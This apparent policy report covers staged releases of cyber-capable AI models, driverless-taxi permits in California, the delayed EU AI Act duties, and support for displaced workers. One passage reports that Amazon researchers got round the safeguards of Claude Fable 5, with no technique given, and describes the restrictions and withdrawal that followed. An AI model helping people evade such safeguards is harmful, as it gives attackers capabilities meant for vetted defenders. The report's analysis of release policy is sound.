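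| Serious flaws in open-source software by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws the model rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Of these, flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Flaws that they confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | About 530 |
| Flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

Some of the 530 reports went out unchecked, at the maintainers' request. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, but said several maintainers were overloaded and some had asked it to slow down. Companies repairing their own code did much better, patching over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with an ordinary public model. Early access is therefore of limited use to defenders if nobody pays for the repairs.

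On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that, as far as the company knew, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable uses the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, but passes risky requests to a weaker one.

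New safeguards thus triggered the general release. Anthropic says it had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before, so it may have finished them that week. But it had not published a test the safeguards had to pass, so outsiders could not tell whether they were ready. Publishing the conditions for each stage in advance would make it harder to lower the standard when a launch is due.

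The US government intervened three days after the public release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and on 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using both new models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. It restored Fable on 1 July with a new safeguard that, by its own account, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests.

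Anthropic found that several weaker models could do everything the Amazon researchers had got Fable to do. If Anthropic is right, the government forced a costly withdrawal over a minor fault. Anthropic and several other companies are now drafting a common scale that would rate such faults by how much an attacker gains, how many kinds of task the technique works for, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily others could find the technique. With an agreed scale, a government could reserve full withdrawal for the most serious faults.

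### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted some of Astra's abilities rather than the whole model. In early August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that days later, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of its existing model that refused fewer security requests. This let defenders start work before Astra came out.

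When OpenAI began releasing Astra in September, it limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, most of which OpenAI declined to name. OpenAI planned to extend access next to members of Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders, once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration". It did not give a numerical threshold for this. OpenAI also regards security sales as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a reason to widen access early.

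On 5 November OpenAI introduced a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of customers. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), the model had already found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox and 948 potential ones in Linux. The Linux work cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. OpenAI prepared patches for Linux as well as reports, and the owners had reportedly patched everything it found. This record is much better than Anthropic's in its first weeks, but it comes from a preview by the company that sells the model.

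There is also evidence from outside the companies. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a review in which two European Union security bodies used models from OpenAI and others to look for flaws in 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between an AI ability's first appearance and its wide availability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that using this time to build defences is more realistic, and less authoritarian, than trying to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise treats adaptation as necessary alongside limits on what AI can do.

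A developer only partly controls how long the buffer lasts. It ends when any company releases a comparable model without good safeguards, or when someone steals one. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, as Epoch AI estimates, the buffer that began with Mythos Preview's announcement in April would have ended in August. Anthropic was more optimistic in June, when it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

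Four months is very little time to repair software. By convention, people who find a flaw give the software's maintainers up to 90 days to fix it before publishing it. If a defender finds a flaw 30 days into the buffer and the maintainers take the full 90 days, the buffer will end before any hospital or power company has installed the patch. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, so maintainers with enough staff can fix flaws much faster.

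By November the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and restricted models seemed small. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports a test by the company Vals on simulated corporate networks. An open-weight model from DeepSeek completed 73% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the best OpenAI model available only to trusted partners. This is a second-hand report of one company's tests, but it suggests that seven months after Mythos Preview appeared, the buffer was nearly gone.

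A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that autumn became known as "Black October". The AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes it as the moment AI's cyber risks began to materialise (Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). But he also thinks the strain on people responding to the flaws looks like a sign that the system is working. A rise in disclosures may mean defenders are finding more flaws before attackers do. The number of attacks on flaws that already had a patch would be a better measure of whether the buffer was too short.

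Restrictions also hold back defenders. The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue disadvantage them against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. This complaint becomes stronger as open models catch up with restricted ones. Developers should therefore restrict access most tightly when an ability is new, and widen it for defenders as the measured gap closes.

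### The case for releasing early and often

OpenAI has long argued that frequent releases make the introduction of AI more gradual. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Sam Altman wrote that releasing successively more powerful systems gives people and institutions time to understand them and adapt. He preferred this to building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. OpenAI had already released GPT-2 in four successively larger sizes during 2019, monitoring for misuse as it did so.

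People find it hard to prepare for something they have never used. Teachers, for example, learned more about AI and homework from a few months of ChatGPT than they could have from a technical report. The argument for frequent releases works best for faults that appear in ordinary use and that a developer can correct. It is much weaker when the first few people to misuse a model could do lasting damage. The public also learns little from these releases about models that a company uses only internally.

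The main objection to early release is that it speeds up the race between AI companies. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Google reportedly declared a "code red" and hurried to release a competing chatbot. In 2023 Toner and two colleagues criticised the launch for encouraging companies to cut corners, and praised Anthropic for holding back its own chatbot. If an early release gives institutions three more months to learn about one model but brings the next one forward by six months, they have less time to prepare.

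A developer can avoid part of this trade-off by announcing an ability before making it widely available. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, so even organisations without access had two months' warning. Rivals still learned from the announcement what was possible, but it gave them no finished product to copy.

### Driverless taxis in California

California has for years used stages to introduce self-driving cars, an AI system that can kill people. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles first lets a company test its cars with a person ready to take over, then without one. The company needs another permit to deploy the cars. The California Public Utilities Commission separately decides whether the company may carry passengers, at first for free and later for a fare.

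Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, got its permit for driverless testing in October 2018. Cruise, which General Motors controlled, got its permit two years later. In August 2023 the commission let both companies charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour, although city officials objected that the cars were obstructing fire engines.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. It found the cars unsafe and said Cruise had misrepresented their safety, partly by not showing officials the dragging at first. Cruise disputed this, but later admitted to giving federal investigators a false report and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's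 taxis in December 2024.

Waymo kept its permits and grew from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025 across its American cities. A peer-reviewed study by its researchers covered the first 7.1 million miles without a human driver, up to October 2023. The cars had 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.8 for human drivers in the same areas. Over that distance, this meant about 4 crashes instead of 20. By September 2025, Waymo had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. It reported about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and about 90% fewer crashes with a serious injury.

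Waymo calculates these figures itself, but it uses crash reports that federal law requires, and the advantage persisted as mileage grew 18-fold. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers.

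Expansion also revealed faults that earlier stages had missed. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. The same month, a power cut in San Francisco left many of its cars stuck at dark traffic lights. Cars with the same software can all make the same mistake at once, whereas a human driver's mistake usually affects one car.

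The release of general AI would benefit from similar separate permissions, honest incident reports and a regulator able to suspend a system within weeks. Both companies had passed the same stages by August 2023, so the power to suspend mattered as much as the earlier tests. The comparison with human performance is harder to copy, because police record car crashes but nobody records how often paralegals or junior analysts make serious mistakes. To make that comparison, an organisation would have to measure its staff's error rate before introducing AI.

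A taxi also does one job in a defined area, while a general model can do thousands of jobs anywhere, so approval for one use is weak evidence that the model is ready for another. A hospital might let a model draft letters, then suggest diagnoses, and only much later change a dose, requiring new evidence each time.

### The EU's postponed duties for high-risk uses

The European Union's AI Act also bases its duties on how a system is used. Its high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, marking exams, policing, running critical infrastructure, and safety functions in products such as medical devices. Providers must test these systems for accuracy and security, keep logs, let people oversee and stop them, and monitor them after sale. These duties closely match the requirements for widening a staged release.

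Most of them were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It did not postpone the main duties for general-purpose models.

The European Commission argued that the technical standards were late and that many member states had not yet appointed the authorities to enforce the rules. Companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly how. In 2025, dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year delay, saying that unclear and overlapping rules were making Europe less competitive.

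More than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions opposed the Commission's wider plan to loosen digital rules. Critics of the delay argued that it would leave people without protection from faulty or biased decisions for longer, and that it rewarded companies that had not prepared. The Act also largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A later date therefore leaves more systems exempt for years.

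The missing standards were a good reason for some delay, because an inspector can't judge accuracy without an agreed way to measure it. They are a weaker reason for fixed dates. The Commission had originally proposed to have the duties start soon after the standards were ready, and no later than the new dates. Fixed dates make planning easier, but if the standards are ready early, people will wait unnecessarily for protection, and if they are late, companies will ask for another postponement.

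An employer can already refuse to buy hiring software unless the seller provides test results, logs and a way to switch it off. But a job applicant whom the software wrongly rejects can't enforce a contract between two companies, and would have to rely on existing laws against discrimination and misuse of personal data.

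## How to prepare workers and public institutions

People can lose their jobs to an AI system even if developers have tested and released it carefully. Governments and employers can prepare by finding out which workers would struggle to find new jobs and deciding in advance what help to offer, who will pay for it and when it will start.

### Who is exposed, and who could adjust

Economists often measure an occupation's exposure to AI by the share of its tasks that a language model could help people do in half the time. A high score doesn't mean that the job will disappear, or that losing it would be equally hard for everyone. A marketing manager with savings in a large city has better prospects than a 60-year-old secretary in a small town, even if their jobs are equally exposed.

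Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, therefore combined exposure with a measure of how well workers could cope with losing their jobs. They scored 356 occupations, which cover about 96% of the American workforce, on four characteristics:

- typical savings, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracting unsecured debts
- how closely the occupation's skills match those used in other jobs, especially in large and growing occupations
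- how many jobs there are per square mile where the workers live
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score

The measure of adaptive capacity gives its four components equal weight and ranks occupations from 0 to 100. Of the 37.1 million people in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI, 26.5 million work in occupations in the upper half for adaptive capacity, and 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, work in occupations in the bottom quarter.

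| Occupation | Tasks exposed to AI | Adaptive capacity rank | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries (except legal, medical and executive) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Information systems managers | 56% | 99 | 646,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |

The clerks and secretaries in the table make up about 5 million of the 6.1 million workers. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, found that 86% of the 6.1 million are women. These workers are spread fairly evenly across the country. In nine out of ten urban areas, they make up between 3.1% and 5.2% of the workforce, with the highest shares in college towns and state capitals. A programme that targets occupations would therefore reach more of these workers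 than one that targets a few regions, which is how governments often respond to factory closures.

The ranking can't predict who will lose their job, and its averages hide differences within occupations. A young programmer, for example, may have none of the savings that give programmers as a group a good score. The ranking also counts a high share of older workers as a disadvantage but not a high share of beginners, although the employment gap in exposed jobs has so far appeared among people aged 22 to 25.

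The evidence for the four measures also comes mostly from layoffs that affected one employer or area while similar jobs elsewhere survived. If AI replaced secretaries, receptionists and payroll clerks at the same time, a secretary's skills would transfer mainly to jobs that were also disappearing.

### Telephone operators

In 1920, about 4% of young, white, American-born working women were telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next twenty years, AT&T replaced most of its local operators in over half of the American telephone network with dial telephones and mechanical switches.

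AT&T replaced telephone operators with mechanical switching one city or exchange at a time, which lets economists compare places that had switched with similar places that hadn't yet. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) followed about 27,000 operators from one census to the next, using family trees to trace women who had changed their names when they married.

Preparing a telephone exchange for the changeover took two to three years, although the changeover took only minutes. Up to 40% of operators left each year anyway. At that rate, a company that stopped hiring permanent staff would lose 64% of its operators in two years and 78% in three. Those losses are close to the 50% to 80% fall in the number of young operators after a changeover. But the women who would have stayed for a whole career were the least likely to leave during the preparation period.

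These women lost the most. Ten years after the switch, operators over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working than they would have been without it. Of those who still had jobs, about one in ten were in a lower-paying occupation because of the switch. In a survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 51 had found work within a year, but many had been unemployed in between and later earned less.

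Young women who entered the labour market after the switch did much better. They were as likely to have a job as earlier generations had been, because growth in other jobs, especially secretarial and restaurant work, made up for the lost operator jobs. Much of the new secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. This recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, when employers had less reason to create new jobs.

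Gradual introduction therefore seems to have given the economy time to create other jobs, but it didn't protect the people already working as operators. AI may leave less time to adjust, because a new model can reach every city on the same day, whereas only 32% of AT&T's telephones had dials by 1930 and 60% by 1940. Secretarial work, which absorbed many of the women who would once have become operators, is now among the jobs most exposed to AI.

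### The dockworkers' agreement

Dockworkers on the American West Coast bargained over mechanisation before it took their jobs. Their union's rules had limited how much cargo a crane could lift at once, set the size of work gangs, and sometimes made men handle the same cargo twice. In October 1960 the union gave up most of these rules in return for money and guarantees.

Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), employers could use labour-saving machines and did not have to hire unnecessary workers, but they could not make anyone work dangerously hard. Employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, bringing the total to $29 million. The fund paid for early retirement and other benefits, and guaranteed a minimum number of paid hours a week.

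The guarantee covered only fully registered dockworkers, and only hours lost to the new methods, not to a fall in trade. If the fund ran short, everyone's payments would shrink in proportion. Cargo grew so quickly in the 1960s that the union never needed to draw on the guarantee. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* estimates that the agreement saved the industry about $200 million, so the workers' fund came to roughly a seventh of the savings.

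Shipping containers later eliminated far more work than the 1960 agreement had allowed for. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1974) describes the strike that followed, which closed the ports for a total of 134 days in 1971 and 1972. The new contract guaranteed fully registered workers 36 hours' pay a week and a second class of workers 18 hours. Employers capped their liability at $5.2 million a year, about $350 for each of the 15,000 strikers, so the guarantee could protect a minority who were short of work but not most of the workforce at once.

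AJOT quotes Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, who wrote in 1979 that the workers had suffered only a temporary setback. Fairley was not neutral, since he had helped negotiate the agreement, but the union did keep its bargaining power. Labor Notes' *Longshore Union Calls It a Win* reports that a later contract let employers eliminate 400 to 600 clerks' jobs but guaranteed the clerks work until they retired.

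The established dockworkers did much better than the older telephone operators. Workers with weaker guarantees and people who might otherwise have become dockworkers bore some of the losses instead. The union won these terms because it could close every port on the coast. Few American office clerks belong to a union, so most would need a law or a generous employer to get similar terms.

### What trials show about the main policies

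**Training.** Courses that prepare people for vacancies in a particular industry have the best record. In the WorkAdvance trial, four American organisations randomly chose which of about 2,600 applicants would get training, help finding a job and later coaching. Lawrence Katz and colleagues compared this trial with similar ones and found earnings gains of roughly 10% to 40%, mainly because people moved into better-paid work. Year Up, a one-year programme for people aged 18 to 24, raised earnings by about $7,000 a year and cost about $28,000 per person, so the extra earnings matched the cost after about four years.

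Ordinary government retraining has done worse. In a trial of more than 30,000 people in the main federal employment programme, counselling raised earnings, but also offering to pay for training brought no measurable further gain within 30 months.

The successful courses were also small and selective. WorkAdvance accepted about one applicant in five and served about 1,300 people. If AI displaced a fifth of the 6.1 million vulnerable workers, about 1.2 million people would need help, more than 900 times as many. At $28,000 each, this would cost $34 billion, which the United States could afford. Finding enough good teachers and willing employers would be harder. Some of the best courses also prepared people for computer support and office work, which AI may now do.

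Small trials can also overstate the benefit to society if trainees take jobs that other applicants would have got. In a French trial that varied the share of young jobseekers who got job counselling across 235 areas, some of the gains came at other jobseekers' expense, especially where work was scarce. A training programme that starts during mass layoffs could have the same problem.

**Wage insurance** pays people part of the difference when they lose a job and take a worse-paid one. An American programme for workers displaced by trade paid half the difference for up to two years, up to $10,000 in total, if they were at least 50 and the new job paid no more than $50,000. Someone who went from $45,000 to $35,000 would get $5,000 a year. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people just above and just below the age limit and found that eligible workers were roughly 8 to 17 percentage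 points more likely to have a job during the first two years. They also found that the programme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits.

A Canadian trial in the 1990s was less encouraging. It offered displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found full-time work within six months, but this raised the share who did so by only about 4 percentage points. Both programmes also ran while most of the economy was healthy. Wage insurance encourages people to accept lower-paid jobs, so it can't help if no jobs are available.

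**Income support.** In the largest recent American cash trial, which Sam Altman helped to fund, 1,000 people on low incomes got $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others got $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that the first group worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the second and had about $1,500 a year less in other income, equal to an eighth of the money they were given. Most people therefore kept working when they could. The trial can't show what would happen to wages, prices or taxes if everyone got the money. Paying $12,000 a year to every American adult would cost over $3 trillion, about a tenth of national output.

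Unemployment insurance has been tested on a much larger scale. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) cites studies of the Great Recession and the pandemic that found longer benefits helped families keep up essential spending and did little to discourage people from looking for work. Both shocks were temporary, though. If AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, the government would have to pay benefits for much longer.

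**Taxes that slow automation.** In some economic models, a temporary tax on automation helps displaced workers, but nobody has tested such a tax on AI. South Korea took a much weaker step in 2017, when it reduced a tax break for investment in automation. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimate that the United States taxes labour at over 25% but equipment and software at about 5%. A government could therefore begin by narrowing that gap, before it tries to define which software counts as AI.

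The dockworkers' 1972 contract included a tax of this sort. Employers had to pay $1 a ton on containers that workers outside the union had packed or unpacked near the port, and the money was to help pay for the guaranteed hours. A federal judge ruled the tax illegal one day after the parties announced that the contract was in force. A legislature that wants such a tax ready for an emergency should therefore settle its legal basis well in advance.

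### China's targets and Britain's programme

China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. The plan sets a target for AI devices and agents to reach over 70% use in six broad areas, including industry, public services and government, by 2027, and over 90% by 2030. Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, has 50 recommendations, mostly about building the AI industry and increasing AI use. In January 2026 the British government added a target of giving 10 million workers basic AI skills by 2030.

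| | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| What has a date | Use of AI, in 2027 and 2030 | Public computing power (20 times as much by 2030) and number of workers trained |
| Who pays | National and local government and investors, with no total given | Government, with technology companies providing many courses free |
| What would change the plan | Officials assess risks to employment, but there is no threshold | A government unit monitors AI's effect on jobs, but there is no threshold |
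| Help for displaced workers | Training and support for finding new work, with no target | Training, but no new guarantee of income |

Both are mainly plans for faster uptake. The Chinese plan does tell officials to steer innovation towards fields that create jobs and to reduce the damage to employment. But an official can miss that goal without anyone being able to prove it, while the 70% target has a deadline. The State Council also didn't explain how to measure progress towards the target, so local officials may be tempted to count devices that people rarely use.

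Chinese employers may have to pay some of the cost of adjusting to AI. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities published a case in which arbitrators ruled that a company had unlawfully dismissed an employee whose work AI had taken over. If other arbitrators and courts follow this reasoning, companies will have a reason to retrain staff or to cut jobs only as people leave.

Britain's target for helping workers adjust counts how many people are trained, not what happens to them afterwards. Some of the courses take less than 20 minutes. They may help an office worker use a chatbot safely, but they are unlikely to match the results of a year-long programme. A better target would be the share of displaced workers who have a job at close to their old wage a year later. The new monitoring unit could publish that figure by occupation.

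Britain also wants to offer AI tutoring to up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year by the end of 2027. Its health service is introducing tools that write up doctors' notes, and its Ministry of Justice has a three-year plan for transcription and search tools in courts, prisons and probation. In each service, planners should decide what staff will do with the time saved. They should also expect AI to create more work. If AI makes legal claims easier to write and courts receive 20% more of them, the courts will have 8% more work even if a tool cuts the work on each claim by 10%.

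The United States has many proposals but no comparable plan for workers. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) calls the proposals "a soup, not a plan" and suggests a framework that includes "brakes" to gain time.

### Triggers enacted in advance

Amodei worries that AI could go from a toy to something far more capable than people in the several years Congress can take to act. If most of the disruption came within two years, a government that waited for clear evidence before drafting a law would probably be too late. But a legislature can pass a law in advance, with payments that start when a published statistic reaches a set level.

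The United States already does this on a small scale. Most states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, and a programme from 1970 adds up to 13 or 20 weeks when unemployment in a state is high. Anthropic points out that these triggers can act late and unevenly. They also usually require unemployment to be higher than in the previous two years. If AI pushed unemployment to 9% and kept it there, the extension would eventually end because the rate was no longer rising.

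A simpler trigger could add 26 weeks of benefits in every state once national unemployment averaged at least 6% over three months, and stop when the average fell below 5.5%. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The trigger would have started payments during the recessions that began in 1990, 2007 and 2020. After the milder recession of 2001, payments would not have started until 2003, when the average reached 6%. Officials wouldn't need to establish whether AI was the cause, because people who lose their jobs in an ordinary recession need the money too.

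The table shows the estimated cost, assuming a workforce of 170 million and an average benefit of $500 a week. When unemployment is higher, job searches take longer, so a larger share of unemployed people draw the extra benefits.

| Unemployment rate | People unemployed | Share drawing extra benefits | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 10.2 million | One in five | $53 billion |
| 8% | 13.6 million | One in four | $88 billion |
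| 10% | 17 million | One in three | $147 billion |

Even the highest figure is only about half a percent of national output. If unemployment rose steadily from 4.2% to 10% over two years, its three-month average would reach 6% after about eight and a half months. Waiting for 10%, the level at which Anthropic proposes expanding temporary income support, would take about 16 months longer, and by then nearly 7 million more people would be out of work.

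A national unemployment rate can also hide serious damage. If AI displaced a fifth of the 6.1 million vulnerable workers and none found new jobs, unemployment would rise by only 0.7 points, to 4.9%. People who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed, and many of the older telephone operators stopped working. Young people who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance.

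A second trigger could therefore track employment in particular groups of occupations. Manning and Aguirre count 17.8 million people in administrative support jobs. Suppose wage insurance for this group started when its employment fell by 5% in a year, or about 890,000 jobs. If all 890,000 workers took new jobs that paid $10,000 a year less, covering half the loss for two years would cost $8.9 billion. Clerical employment was already shrinking slowly before modern AI, so the threshold has to be well above the usual decline. The monthly survey that counts workers by occupation is also noisy, so a government may need to pay for a larger one.

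A trigger written into law only helps if states can deliver the payments. During the pandemic, many states with old computer systems took months to handle emergency benefits and made billions of dollars of improper payments. While unemployment is low, states need to replace these systems and test the new ones with a simulated surge in claims. Training programmes also need teachers and agreements with employers before the trigger activates, because they can't set up a good course in a month, even with a grant.

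Some measures have to start before any trigger is reached. Anthropic suggests giving people investment accounts whose value would grow with the economy. An account that started with $1,000 and grew by 5% a year would hold only $1,103 after two years, so it would be almost useless in a fast transition. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts would not cushion job losses in the near term.

The right policy also depends on whether the jobs come back. Tax credits for keeping staff make sense when a shock is temporary, but if it is permanent they could tie people's income to work nobody needs. A law could require a review if unemployment stayed above 6% for two years, and continue the payments until the legislature voted on what should replace them.

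At around 10% unemployment, Anthropic would also support rules to slow the displacement of workers, provided that the rules apply to every company. A legislature could enact such a rule with its own trigger. But companies might hurry to automate before the rule took effect, so it would also have to count jobs they had cut in the preceding months.
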